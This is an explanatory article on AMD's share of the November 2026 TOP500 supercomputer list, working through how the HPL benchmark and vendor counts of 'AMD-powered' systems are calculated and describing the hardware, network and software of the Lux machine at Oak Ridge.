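# AMD's share of the November 2026 TOP500 list and the Lux supercomputer

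## The TOP500 list and how it measures a supercomputer

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers with a submitted benchmark result, and a new edition comes out every June and November. The 68th edition appeared on 16 November 2026 at SC26, a supercomputing conference in Chicago. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) credits the American chipmaker AMD with more than 40 percent, though accounts differ on what this is a percentage of. Lux, a new machine that AMD, the computer maker HPE and the US Department of Energy built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered the list at number 14.

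A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, that work on one problem at the same time. Each node is a server with its own processors and memory, and it exchanges data with the other nodes over a very fast network. Every node has at least one central processing unit (CPU), the kind of general-purpose chip that runs a laptop. Many nodes also have accelerators, chips that handle large volumes of arithmetic alongside the CPU. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of simple arithmetic units and work best when a program applies the same operation to many numbers. In November, 291 of the 500 listed machines had accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

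AMD makes both EPYC CPUs for servers and Instinct accelerators for scientific computing and AI. *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More* (Killian, 2026) describes the newest generation, which dates from July 2026, too late for most machines on the November list.

### Getting on the list and dropping off it

From 1986, Hans Meuer published yearly counts of the vector computers (the supercomputers of that time) that each major manufacturer had installed. By 1993 the counts no longer meant much, according to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*, because the field had diversified and the largest machines were enormously faster than the smallest. The TOP500, a ranking by measured speed, replaced these counts that year. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) says the list began as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. Later that year the compilers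 made a second list for a conference in the United States, found it valuable to compare the two, and continued.

A machine can join the list when someone submits its result, along with its maker, site, processors, memory and field of use. For the November 2026 list, TOP500's rules set a deadline of 24 October for submitting new machines and 1 November for installing them or improving a score. The compilers then pick a random sample of entries and ask each supplier to put them in direct contact with the site so they can check the details. They may also verify any score independently and remove an entry without giving a reason.

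The compilers accept only general-purpose systems, meaning ones that can solve a range of scientific problems, and exclude any machine built just to run the benchmark. Machines on a vendor's own premises may account for at most 5 percent of that vendor's total installed performance on the list. This is because the list is meant to provide statistics on the market, which a vendor's own test clusters would distort.

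Submitting a system to the TOP500 is voluntary. The Next Platform (2025) pointed out that the national laboratories in China and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois keep their clusters off the list, even when their staff run the benchmark while testing a new installation.

Most machines drop off the list because faster ones enter above them while their own scores stay the same. In November, the last place required 2.857 petaflops, up from 2.662 in June, ServerNews reported. (One petaflops is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and one exaflops is a thousand petaflops.) The machines that dropped off had spent an average of about 5.4 years on the list, according to *TOP500新增28套超算*, an analysis on the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网. Machines leave only as fast as new ones arrive, and November brought a record low of 27 newcomers.

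### The benchmark

The ranking is based on a single program, High Performance Linpack (HPL), named after a late-1970s package of routines for linear equations. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". The 1979 Linpack user guide had an appendix listing how long 23 computers took to solve a problem with 100 unknowns, so that users could estimate the time their own jobs would take. People kept adding computers to the table, more or less as a hobby.

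HPL solves a system of n linear equations in n unknowns, written as Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of known coefficients, b is a column of n known numbers and x is the column of unknowns. The program fills A with pseudo-random numbers. The system is dense, meaning practically no entry of A is zero, so the machine cannot save work by skipping zeros.

The method is the elimination that many people learn at school. To solve x + 2y = 5 and 4x + 2y = 8, the program first finds the largest x coefficient, 4, and moves that equation to the top. This swap, called pivoting, protects the accuracy of the result, because dividing by a very small coefficient would magnify rounding errors. The program then subtracts a quarter of the top equation from the other one, which eliminates x and leaves 1.5y = 3. So y is 2, and substituting that into the top equation gives x = 1.

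With millions of unknowns, the program repeats these steps for each column. This splits A, with its rows in the new order, into two triangular matrices, L and U, which give LU factorisation its name. L holds the multipliers (the quarter, in the example), and U holds the coefficients that remain after the elimination. The program then uses L and U to find the unknowns one at a time by substitution, which takes very little work compared with the factorisation.

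It is easy to see how much arithmetic this needs. To clear column k, the program has to update about (n − k)² entries, and each update costs one multiplication and one subtraction. The sum of 2(n − k)² over all the columns is about (2/3)n³. Substitution adds a number of operations in the order of n², which hardly matters when n is large. The score is the number of operations divided by the time:

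speed = (2/3)n³ / running time

Because the formula fixes the number of operations in advance, a program that used fewer could get credit for arithmetic it never did. TOP500 therefore prescribes the method as well as the problem. It bans Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices in roughly n^2.82 operations instead of the usual n³. It also bans solving the system at low precision and then refining the answer, and emulating floating-point arithmetic with integers in software. The solution must meet an accuracy bound that in practice requires 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

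Operators choose n, and they make it as large as memory allows. The usual advice is to fill about 80 percent of memory with the matrix. The amount of arithmetic grows with n³ but the matrix only with n², so the chips do more calculations per number fetched when the problem is larger. HPL divides the matrix into small blocks and spreads them across the nodes. Most of the running time then goes into multiplying blocks together, which suits accelerators very well.

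In the data file for the June 2026 list, for example, Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) give LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, a problem size of n = 37,647,359 and a speed of 2.198 exaflops.

- The matrix has n² entries, about 1.42 × 10^15. At eight bytes each they fill some 11 petabytes of memory.
- The factorisation takes (2/3)n³ operations, about 3.56 × 10^22.
- At 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, that comes to about 16,180 seconds, or four and a half hours.

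El Capitan, the American machine in second place, solved a smaller system, with n = 24,768,000. The same formula gives a run of about 93 minutes. El Capitan finished much sooner than LineShine because it had less than a third of the arithmetic to do, but it ranks lower because it did fewer operations per second. LineShine is nearly 18 million times as fast as the top machine of 1993, Fujitsu's NWT, which ran at 124.5 gigaflops (billions of operations per second). NWT solved a system with 31,920 unknowns, which by the formula took just under three minutes.

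### Rmax, Rpeak and number formats

A machine's Rmax is the speed it reaches on HPL, and the list ranks machines by Rmax alone. The list also gives Rpeak, the highest speed the machine's chips could reach in theory. Rpeak is calculated rather than measured, by multiplying the number of operations each chip can complete per clock cycle by its number of cycles per second, then adding the results for all the chips. TOP500 gives the example of an old Intel processor, the Itanium 2, which completed four operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second and so had a peak of 6 gigaflops.

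Supercomputers fall short of their peak by very different margins. LineShine reaches 80 percent of its Rpeak on HPL, El Capitan 64 percent, and Aurora, an Intel machine at Argonne National Laboratory, only 51 percent. LineShine ranks first on the list, but El Capitan would rank first by theoretical speed, because its Rpeak is 2.821 exaflops and LineShine's is 2.736.

TOP500's *About* rejects the frequent suggestion to rank systems by peak performance, because many new systems have been too unstable to complete a Linpack run. A measured score at least proves that the whole machine works for a few hours. The page also acknowledges that no other realistic application comes as close to a machine's peak as Linpack does. It criticizes politicians who treat a rank as valid for every kind of computing, when it reflects only the ability to solve linear equations.

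Operations also differ in the length of the numbers they use. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow greater precision. The FP64 format uses 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant digits. FP8 uses 8 bits, and FP4 uses 4, which allows at most 16 different values. Simulations of physical processes mostly use FP64, because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. AI training and inference (running a trained model) can tolerate much lower precision. They mostly use the shorter formats, in which a chip with the right circuits does many more operations per second.

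HPL counts only FP64 arithmetic. A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, ranks the machines differently because it lets them do most of the work in lower-precision formats and then refine the answer. El Capitan leads the HPL-MxP ranking with 16.7 exaflops, 9.2 times its HPL score, according to TOP500. LineShine is fourth with 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its HPL score, because it lacks accelerators for low-precision arithmetic.

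### The top of the November 2026 list

The first ten places did not change between June and November (TOP500, 2026). The speeds below are in petaflops and come from the June file by Meuer and colleagues.

| Rank | Machine | Country | Rmax | Rpeak | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2,198 | 2,736 | LX2 CPUs |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1,809 | 2,821 | AMD EPYC, AMD Instinct |
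| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1,353 | 2,056 | AMD EPYC, AMD Instinct |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1,012 | 1,980 | Intel Xeon, Intel GPU Max |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1,000 | 1,226 | Nvidia GH200 |
| 6 | HPC7 | Italy | 572 | 861 | AMD EPYC, AMD Instinct |
| 7 | Eagle | United States | 561 | 847 | Intel Xeon, Nvidia H100 |
| 8 | HPC6 | Italy | 478 | 607 | AMD EPYC, AMD Instinct |
| 9 | Fugaku | Japan | 442 | 537 | Fujitsu A64FX |
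| 10 | Alps | Switzerland | 435 | 575 | Nvidia Grace, Nvidia GH200 |

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. It entered the list in June, replacing El Capitan at the top, and was the first machine in China to lead since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017 (TOP500, 2026). Unusually for a machine of this size, it does all its computing on CPUs. The data file lists 13,789,440 cores (a core is a unit of a processor that can run a program by itself). At 304 cores per chip, that makes 45,360 CPUs, close to the total of about 47,000 in 92 cabinets that Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) reports. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, compared with 29.7 for El Capitan, and does less arithmetic per watt.

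LineShine's processors and the network that connects them were designed in China. Experts in a report by The Express Tribune (2026) thought its first-place ranking might reflect China's wish to appear self-sufficient in computing more than its standing in AI. The HPL-MxP scores fit that interpretation, at least for this machine.

HPE built both El Capitan and Frontier, which pair EPYC CPUs with Instinct accelerators. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Frontier is at Oak Ridge, as is Lux, and has about six times Lux's score. The two Italian machines, which belong to the energy company Eni, use the same combination of AMD chips, so AMD supplies the processors for four of the top ten systems. Performance falls quickly further down the list. LineShine is about 770 times as fast as the 500th system, though each is one entry in a count of systems.

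## What "over 40 percent" counts

Roach's headline gives AMD "over 40% of new TOP500 list", "up 14% since last year". If "new" describes the list, AMD has chips in more than 200 of the 500 machines. The percentage could also refer to the 27 machines that are new to the list, and 40 percent of those is about eleven. The first figure would reflect many years of purchases by supercomputing centres, while the second would cover about half a year of new entries.

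The mix-up is understandable because AMD (2026) gave both kinds of figure in one sentence in June, saying that its chips were in 191 systems, up 11 percent in a year, and in 41 percent of the new systems. The 41 percent was 18 of 44 new machines, according to ChannelLife New Zealand, a trade news site. AMD's share of the whole list was then only 38 percent. Anyone who remembered "41 percent" from June could reasonably assume that "over 40 percent" in November also referred to new systems.

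### The whole list

TOP500 publishes statistics on processors, and AMD announces a count of "AMD-powered" systems with each new list. The two counts can differ because AMD includes any system with an AMD CPU, an AMD accelerator or both. The table below compares them. The latest TOP500 figures come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for the June list and from ServerNews for the November list. AMD's counts come from AMD (2025), Electronic Specifier's *AMD outlines growing role in US government and Cloud HPC systems* and the June 2026 announcement.

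| List | Machines with AMD processors (TOP500) | Share of the list | AMD's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 162 | 32.4% | |
| June 2025 | 173 | 34.6% | 172 |
| November 2025 | 178 | 35.6% | 177 |
| June 2026 | 192 | 38.4% | 191 |
| November 2026 | 199 | 39.8% | 201 or 202 (implied) |

The last entry in the table follows from "up 14%". AMD counted 177 systems in November 2025, and 14 percent more than that is 201.8. Because 14 is a rounded number, the true rise could be anything from 13.5 to 14.5 percent, which allows only 201 or 202 systems, or 40.2 or 40.4 percent of the list. The two numbers in the headline are therefore consistent if both describe the whole list.

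The figures do not fit if "14%" is read as percentage points, an easy mistake because the number comes right after a percentage. By its own count, AMD had 35.4 percent of the list in November 2025. Adding 14 points would give 49.4 percent, or 247 machines, which is far above any count. AMD's June announcement, like the headline, used relative growth, with 191 systems being 11 percent more than the 172 of June 2025.

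The claim therefore more likely refers to the whole list. The figures probably come from AMD too, since the metadata of Roach's article still contains an embargo notice for the morning of the release. But TOP500's statistics do not quite support the claim. They list 199 machines with AMD processors, or 39.8 percent, and "over 40 percent" would require at least 201.

### The newcomers

AMD would have needed nine new machines to get past 200, based on TOP500's June count of 192 machines with AMD processors, or ten based on AMD's own count of 191. Eleven of the 27 newcomers would be enough for "over 40 percent" of the new systems, so the same machines could make both readings true.

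This calculation assumes that no AMD machine dropped off the list, that no machine already on it switched to another maker's chips, and that AMD and TOP500 count the same way. At least the first assumption is wrong.

东方财富网's analysis breaks the newcomers down by processor. It finds 28 of them, one more than the official number, because it selects every entry whose first appearance was on the November list. Thirteen have AMD CPUs, seven have Intel CPUs and seven have Grace, a CPU made by Nvidia. The remaining machine has a Chinese processor, from Hygon. With these numbers and the totals for June and November, one can work out how many machines each maker lost:

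| CPU maker | June 2026 | New | Dropped off | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 265 | 7 | 21 | 251 |
| AMD | 192 | 13 | 6 | 199 |
| Nvidia (Grace) | 26 | 7 | 1 | 32 |
| Others | 17 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 500 | 28 | 28 | 500 |

The "dropped off" column comes from subtraction. AMD had 192 machines in June and gained 13, which would have made 205, but it had 199 in November, so six must have dropped off. This still assumes that machines that stayed on the list kept their processors. The June figures come from TOP500 for Intel and AMD and from Nvidia for Grace, and the November figures come from 东方财富网. The departures add up to exactly 28, which is reassuring given that the figures come from three sources.

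The claim is true if it refers only to new systems, since AMD has 13 of the 28, or 46 percent. With the official count of 27, the share is 12 of 27, or 44 percent, if the omitted system is an AMD machine, and 13 of 27, or 48 percent, if it isn't. This is another reason to think the headline was about the whole list, because a company with nearly half of the new systems would be unlikely to advertise "over 40 percent" of them.

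The whole-list reading is harder to confirm. AMD's extra two or three systems could be machines that combine AMD accelerators with another company's CPUs, which AMD would count but TOP500's processor statistics would not. However, at most one of the 28 new machines can fit that description. Of the 23 that have accelerators, 20 use Nvidia's and one uses those of the Chinese company MetaX. One of the remaining two is Lux, which has AMD CPUs as well as AMD accelerators.

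If AMD had counted in November as it did in June, it would have started from 191, added at most 14 new machines and removed about six, for a total of about 199. To reach 201 or 202, it must have included some older machines it had previously left out, or counted on a slightly different basis. In earlier years, AMD's count was always one below TOP500's, even though AMD's definition is broader.

Two machines are 0.4 percent of the list, so the choice of count barely changes the size of AMD's presence, but it does affect the wording. "About 40 percent" is correct on either count, while "over 40 percent" is correct only on AMD's.

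### What makes a machine AMD-powered

Most AMD-powered systems use AMD CPUs but not AMD accelerators. In June, TOP500 counted 32 systems with AMD Instinct accelerators. Even if AMD's count of 191 included all 32, the other 159, or about five in six, qualified through their CPUs alone. Some of those have no accelerators, and others use Nvidia's.

Capella, at the Technical University of Dresden, for example, combines EPYC CPUs with Nvidia H100 GPUs, and ranked 88th on the June list with 24.06 petaflops. Its CPUs run the operating system, prepare the data and pass the heavy calculations to the GPUs, which do nearly all of the arithmetic in an HPL run. AMD can still count Capella because it has AMD processors. AMD's June announcement even names it as one of four AMD systems in the top ten of the Green500, which ranks the TOP500 machines by speed per watt. Another of the four, Otus at Paderborn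 University, also combines EPYC CPUs with H100 GPUs. It seems a stretch to credit AMD with the efficiency of two machines that do most of their arithmetic on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia counts even more generously. In a blog post on the same June list, Nvidia claimed that its technology ran 81 percent of the TOP500, or more than 400 machines. This total includes every machine that has one of three things:

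- Nvidia GPUs, which were in 238 machines (48 percent of the list)
- Nvidia networking, which connected 376 machines (75 percent)
- Grace CPUs, which were in 26 machines (5 percent)

The three groups add up to 640, so they overlap a great deal. Of the 405 machines that make up 81 percent of the list, only 238 have Nvidia GPUs, so around 167, a third of the list, must qualify in some other way, nearly all of them through the network. Networking matters because a slow network can leave fast chips waiting for data, but a machine with an Nvidia network may do all of its arithmetic on chips from Intel or AMD.

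AMD and Nvidia counted some of the same machines in the top ten of the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. Nvidia claimed that the top eight ran on its GPUs and that nine of the ten used its technology. The other two, Portage and AMD Ouranos, have AMD CPUs and accelerators. Portage uses HPE's Slingshot network, but Ouranos uses Nvidia's InfiniBand, so it must be Nvidia's ninth machine. AMD claimed four of the ten, including Ouranos, so three machines appear in both companies' counts.

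The two companies' counts also overlap on the full list. Nvidia's 405 machines and AMD's 191 add up to 596, so at least 96 of the 500 must be in both counts (give or take a few, since 81 percent is a rounded figure). The real overlap is probably larger, because the figure of 96 assumes that every machine is in at least one count, and LineShine, which uses Chinese processors and a Chinese network, is in neither.

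Nvidia said its technology was in nearly nine out of ten of the systems new to the June list, and AMD said its own was in 41 percent. There were 44 new systems, so at least about 13 had technology from both. ChannelLife's description of AMD's 18 machines as the most of any silicon vendor can't be right by Nvidia's broad count, which gives Nvidia about 39. It could be right for CPUs, where AMD's main rival is Intel.

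The overlap remained in November. Of the 28 newcomers in 东方财富网's count, 20 had Nvidia GPUs and 13 had AMD CPUs. Only seven had Intel CPUs and seven had Grace, so at least six of the machines with Nvidia GPUs must have had AMD CPUs. That is close to half of AMD's new machines, if not more.

AMD's 40 percent and Nvidia's 81 percent can therefore include the same machines, so they are not shares of one market and need not add up to 100. A new machine with EPYC hosts and Nvidia GPUs raises both. A fair comparison has to cover one component at a time. The November statistics assign each machine's CPUs to a single maker, and AMD's share is 39.8 percent to Nvidia's 6.4. Nvidia leads in accelerators. Of the 277 accelerated machines TOP500 counted in June, 238 (86 percent) used Nvidia chips and 32 (12 percent) used AMD's Instinct chips.

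### Counting speed instead of machines

All of these shares count every machine equally, so the slowest one on the list counts as much as El Capitan. AMD's position in accelerators looks very different when measured by share of the list's combined speed.

The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) breaks down the computing capacity of the November 2025 list. The 500 machines had a combined theoretical peak speed (Rpeak) of 22.16 exaflops and a combined HPL score of 14.99 exaflops. Machines with accelerators accounted for 19.11 exaflops of the Rpeak total, or 86.2 percent. Of that accelerated capacity, Nvidia GPUs had 51.3 percent, AMD 37.8 percent and Intel 10.9 percent, and all other vendors had a fraction of a percent.

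Converted to speeds, AMD's 37.8 percent is about 7.2 exaflops and Nvidia's 51.3 percent about 9.8. As shares of the whole list, including the machines without accelerators, they come to about 33 and 44 percent. So AMD went from roughly an eighth of the accelerated machines to well over a third of their speed. (The machine count is from June 2026 and the speeds are from seven months earlier, but the difference is far too big for the dates to explain.)

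El Capitan and Frontier have a combined Rpeak of 4.877 exaflops, about two thirds of AMD's 7.2. If both were excluded from the list, AMD would have about 2.3 of the remaining 14.2 exaflops, or 16 percent, and Nvidia's share would rise to 69 percent. Both machines belong to the US Department of Energy. If the department had chosen another supplier for them, AMD would have had only two fewer machines on the list but would have lost more than half of its performance share.

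Intel's GPU share depends even more on a single customer. Its 10.9 percent is about 2.1 exaflops, nearly all of it from Aurora.

The headline of Morgan (2026), *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, puts the two companies about level in June 2026. AMD gained in the first half of the year. Eni's HPC7 joined the list in June, and its Rpeak alone equals 12 percent of the AMD total from November 2025.

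The HPL scores also give a minimum for AMD's share of the list's total performance. In June, the five fastest machines with AMD accelerators were El Capitan, Frontier, HPC7, HPC6 and LUMI, a Finnish machine with 379.7 petaflops. Together they reached 4.59 of the list's 18.74 exaflops, or 24.5 percent. In November the list's total grew to 19.57 exaflops, and Lux added 0.22 exaflops to AMD's total. If LUMI kept its June score, these five machines and Lux, 1.2 percent of the systems on the list, had 4.81 exaflops, or 24.6 percent of the total. AMD's true share is higher because more than two dozen smaller machines also use Instinct chips.

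The 28 systems new to the November list show the same pattern on a smaller scale. 东方财富网 puts their combined HPL score at about 1.0 exaflops, or 5.1 percent of the list's total. At most two of the 28 used AMD accelerators, but Lux alone contributed 22 percent of the combined score. The largest contribution, 34 percent, came from HANGANG, a South Korean machine with Nvidia chips that entered at number 12 with 342.6 petaflops.

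Morgan argues that combined capacity is the share that matters, "because flops, like tokens, are money". A vendor does earn far more from a machine like El Capitan than from one at the bottom of the list, and counting machines hides that difference. But a petaflops from an older machine usually cost more than one from a new machine, so combined capacity is only a rough guide to what a vendor earned. It is also a poor guide to how many institutions chose that vendor.

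Morgan also looks only at new machines and excludes the many submitted by cloud providers and telecom companies, on the grounds that they do no real scientific computing. This exclusion would have greatly changed the set of new machines a few years ago, but it would hardly change the November 2026 set, because only two of the 28 machines in 东方财富网's analysis came from industry.

The problem with performance shares is that one machine can shift all of them. El Capitan and Frontier had 16.2 percent of the list's total HPL speed in November, and would have had 18.2 percent without LineShine. AMD's performance share fell because China submitted LineShine, although no AMD customer had shut down a system.

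The result also depends on the number format. These shares are for FP64 arithmetic, where AMD does well. Nvidia prefers to compare AI throughput. In June it claimed that its machines on the list delivered more than twice the training throughput of all other platforms combined, and nearly three times the inference throughput. Nvidia did not show the calculation, but it could well have about half of the accelerated speed in FP64 and a much larger share in the shorter formats that AI uses.

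The table collects the shares for single components.

| Measure | AMD | Nvidia | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 machines, by CPU (November 2026) | 39.8% | 6.4% | 50.2% |
| New machines, by CPU (November 2026, 28 machines) | 46% | 25% | 25% |
| Accelerated machines, by accelerator (June 2026) | 12% | 86% | under 3% |
| Peak speed of accelerated machines, by accelerator (November 2025) | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% |

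The share of all 500 machines shows how widely supercomputing centres have adopted a company's CPUs. It changes slowly, since one machine moves it by only 0.2 points, and it reflects decisions that may be five years old or more. The share of new machines is closer to what centres are buying now, but a single machine accounted for almost four points in November, so the change from 41 percent in June to 46 percent could easily be chance. The count of accelerated machines shows whose accelerators a typical centre has, and by that measure AMD is still a small supplier. The performance share shows who supplies the largest machines, and AMD does very well there because of a handful of customers.

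### What Intel lost

AMD gained CPU share mostly from Intel. According to 东方财富网, Intel processors were in 82 percent of the listed machines in November 2021, or about 410. TOP500 put the share at 57 percent in November 2025 and 53 percent in June 2026. For November 2026, ServerNews reports 50.4 percent and 东方财富网 reports 50.2 percent, or about 252 and 251 machines.

AMD gained only some of the machines that Intel lost. Over the last of those five years, Intel's count fell by 34, from 285 to 251, while AMD's rose by 21. Nvidia's Grace rose by 14, from 18 machines to 32, and the remaining makers lost one. So Nvidia gained two machines for every three that AMD gained, even though it only recently began to sell server CPUs. A Grace CPU usually comes in the same package as an Nvidia GPU, as in HANGANG's GH200, and a centre that buys the package doesn't need a host CPU from Intel or AMD. AMD could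 lose machines to Nvidia this way in future too.

Intel's losses in November were mostly old machines falling off the bottom of the list. Of the 28 Intel machines that left, 24 had no accelerators, and most of these used Skylake or Cascade Lake, Intel processor generations from 2017 to 2019. Intel's share fell because only seven new Intel machines joined the list.

All seven of Intel's new machines use its CPUs as hosts for GPUs. The five new machines that run on CPUs alone, a type Intel used to dominate, all have AMD processors. They include the CPU section of HANGANG and machines for the US Navy and the US Army Corps of Engineers. The CPUs in such a machine do all the arithmetic, so the contract is worth more to the CPU maker than an order for hosts. Eleven of the new machines use Turin, AMD's fifth generation of EPYC, and only one uses Granite Rapids, the most recent Intel generation among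 the new machines.

In November, Intel still had 52 more machines on the list than AMD, down from 107 more a year earlier. If the gap kept closing at that speed, AMD would draw level around the end of 2027, but there are two reasons to doubt this forecast. So few new machines are entering the list that its composition changes more slowly than it used to. AMD's own machines are also getting old. The most common processor on the whole list is the EPYC 7763 from 2021, with 34 machines, and the still older EPYC 7742 is in another 26. Together they make up 30 percent of AMD's total. Many of these machines will soon reach the age at which Intel's have been dropping off the list.

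## How Lux is built

Lux consists of a little over 500 identical servers with eight GPUs each. AMD supplies the CPUs, GPUs and network chips, and HPE builds the servers. Nearly all of the machine's speed comes from the GPUs, which are AMD Instinct MI355X accelerators.

### The accelerator

The MI355X consists of several chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that share a package and work as one chip. A manufacturing flaw can ruin the whole piece it lands on, so making several small pieces wastes less silicon than making one large one. The package also contains the chip's memory, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) called HBM3E. The memory chips are stacked beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires that can carry data at the same time.

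OLCF, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, runs Lux and gives these figures for each MI355X:

- 288 GB of memory
- 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read or write that memory
- 78 teraflops in FP64 (one teraflops is 10^12 operations per second)
- 5 petaflops in FP8

The chip is therefore 64 times as fast in FP8 as in FP64, although an FP64 number is only eight times as long. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so many FP8 multipliers fit in the space of one for FP64. The ratio also depends on how much of the chip AMD gave to each format. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the MI355X's architecture, CDNA 4, handles AI work in several number formats better than its predecessor. It is also better at matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in an AI model.

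A GPU's memory limits the size of the models it can work with, especially in training. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a common method needs 16 bytes of memory for each. Two bytes hold the parameter and two hold its gradient, which shows how to change it. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that smooth the changes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB. Four MI355X chips have just enough memory for this, at 1,152 GB in total, but a real training run would use more chips because it also stores intermediate results.

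Running a finished model takes much less memory. In FP8, the same 70 billion parameters need only 70 GB and fit on one chip. Memory bandwidth then limits the speed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. At 8 terabytes per second, reading 70 GB takes 8.75 milliseconds, so one conversation can get at most about 114 tokens per second. Each token also requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations. At 5 petaflops these take 0.028 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

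Operators get around this by answering many requests together, because one pass through the parameters can serve all of them. On these figures, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters if the chip handled about 310 requests at once. But each request needs its own memory for the text the model has processed so far, so a chip with more memory can serve more users at once or work with longer documents.

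Bandwidth matters for simulation too. An FP64 number takes up eight bytes, so the MI355X can fetch a trillion of them per second and perform 78 operations on each. HPL reuses every number often enough to keep the chip busy. Many simulations do only a few operations per number, so they benefit more from extra bandwidth than from extra teraflops. Electronics360 also points to programs in which an AI model and a physics simulation exchange large data sets as they run.

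### The server

Lux uses HPE's ProLiant Compute XD685 server, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's news service. According to TOP500, PERUN, number 182 on the June list, also uses this model, with Nvidia H200 GPUs.

The exact CPU is less certain. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD retains first place on the Top500 list* says that Lux uses fifth-generation EPYC chips, which AMD calls Turin. ServeTheHome also guessed Turin, based on the standard that connects the chips inside the server. PERUN's servers also have fifth-generation EPYC chips, so Turin is very likely. Each server probably has two CPUs, since AMD's *Node Reference Guide* describes nodes in AMD's own clusters with eight MI355X GPUs and two 128-core EPYC chips. As in Capella, the CPUs mostly prepare data and send work to the GPUs.

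The eight GPUs have 2.3 TB of memory in total. By the 16-byte rule, that is enough to train a model with about 144 billion parameters, again not counting intermediate results. Each GPU has direct links to the other seven, and these are much faster than the network between servers. Programs that split a model into pieces therefore keep the pieces that exchange the most data within one server where possible.

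Each server also has over 24 TB of flash storage, about ten times its GPU memory. Training programs can copy their data there once and then read it many times without using the network. They can also save checkpoints there, which are regular copies of everything the program needs to resume after a failure. Checkpoints matter in a cluster of this size because a job that uses thousands of GPUs usually has to stop when one fails. A checkpoint on local flash is quick to write but can be lost if the server fails, so careful users also keep copies elsewhere.

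OLCF's specifications for Lux don't include its power draw or cooling. *HPE XD685*, by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, describes the server as "direct liquid-cooled", meaning coolant flows through metal plates on the chips. Electronics360 also calls it liquid-cooled.

### The network

Every GPU in Lux has its own network card, which can send 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. A server's eight cards can together send 400 gigabytes per second. Each GPU reads its own memory 160 times as fast as its card can send data.

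The cards matter during training. Suppose each server holds a full copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, split evenly across its eight GPUs. The servers work on different examples, so after each step they must average their gradients to keep the copies identical.

- At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB per GPU.
- The usual method of averaging has each GPU send about twice its share, or 35 GB.
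- At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes 0.7 seconds.

With a single card per server, it would take 5.6 seconds, and the GPUs could spend much of that time waiting. Programs can hide some but not all of the delay by sending the first gradients while the GPUs are still computing the rest. One congested connection can hold up every server in the job.

Lux's network uses Ultra Ethernet, an open standard that adapts Ethernet to AI and high-performance computing. Ordinary Ethernet usually sends all the packets of one transfer along the same route, so two large transfers can end up sharing one cable while others are nearly empty. Ultra Ethernet can spread a single transfer over many routes, and the receiving network card puts each packet in the right place even if it arrives out of order.

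The network technology comes from AMD's Pensando line. SiliconANGLE says Pensando's data processing units handle network traffic and can also take over tasks such as encryption from the server's CPUs.

### From one chip to the published totals

OLCF says only that Lux has "4,000+" GPUs in "500+" nodes. Dividing the machine's peak FP64 speed of 317 petaflops by 78 teraflops per GPU gives an estimate of 4,064 GPUs, which would fill 508 servers at eight GPUs each.

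The division comes out exact partly by luck, because both speeds are rounded. If one chip's real speed is anywhere from 77.5 to 79 teraflops, Lux could have between 501 and 512 servers, or 4,008 to 4,096 GPUs. The table uses the middle estimate and compares the results with OLCF's totals.

| | One MI355X | 4,064 of them | OLCF's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 speed | 78 teraflops | 317 petaflops | 317 petaflops |
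| FP8 speed | 5 petaflops | 20.3 exaflops | 20 exaflops |
| FP4 speed | 10 petaflops (implied) | 40.6 exaflops | 40 exaflops |
| GPU memory | 288 GB | 1.17 PB | 1.1 PB |

The FP64 row matches by construction, so only the other rows serve as a check. OLCF gives no FP4 speed for a single chip, but its FP4 total implies about 10 petaflops per chip. That is twice the FP8 speed, as expected for numbers half as long. The memory total is slightly low. OLCF may have rounded it down or used binary units, in which a petabyte is about 13 percent larger.

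All the speeds are theoretical peaks, like Rpeak. On HPL, Lux reached 220.79 petaflops. The 40 exaflops is Lux's peak at FP4 precision, so it does not show that Lux is larger than El Capitan, whose Rpeak of 2.8 exaflops is for FP64.

### Software and the two schedulers

Programs use the GPUs through ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. ROCm is a collection of compilers, mathematical libraries and tools for finding the slow parts of a program. One part, HIP, lets programmers write GPU code in C++. It is so similar to CUDA that software can do much of the work of converting a CUDA program. Another part, RCCL, moves data between GPUs and handles operations such as averaging gradients. Most AI researchers never call either directly, because frameworks such as PyTorch do it for them.

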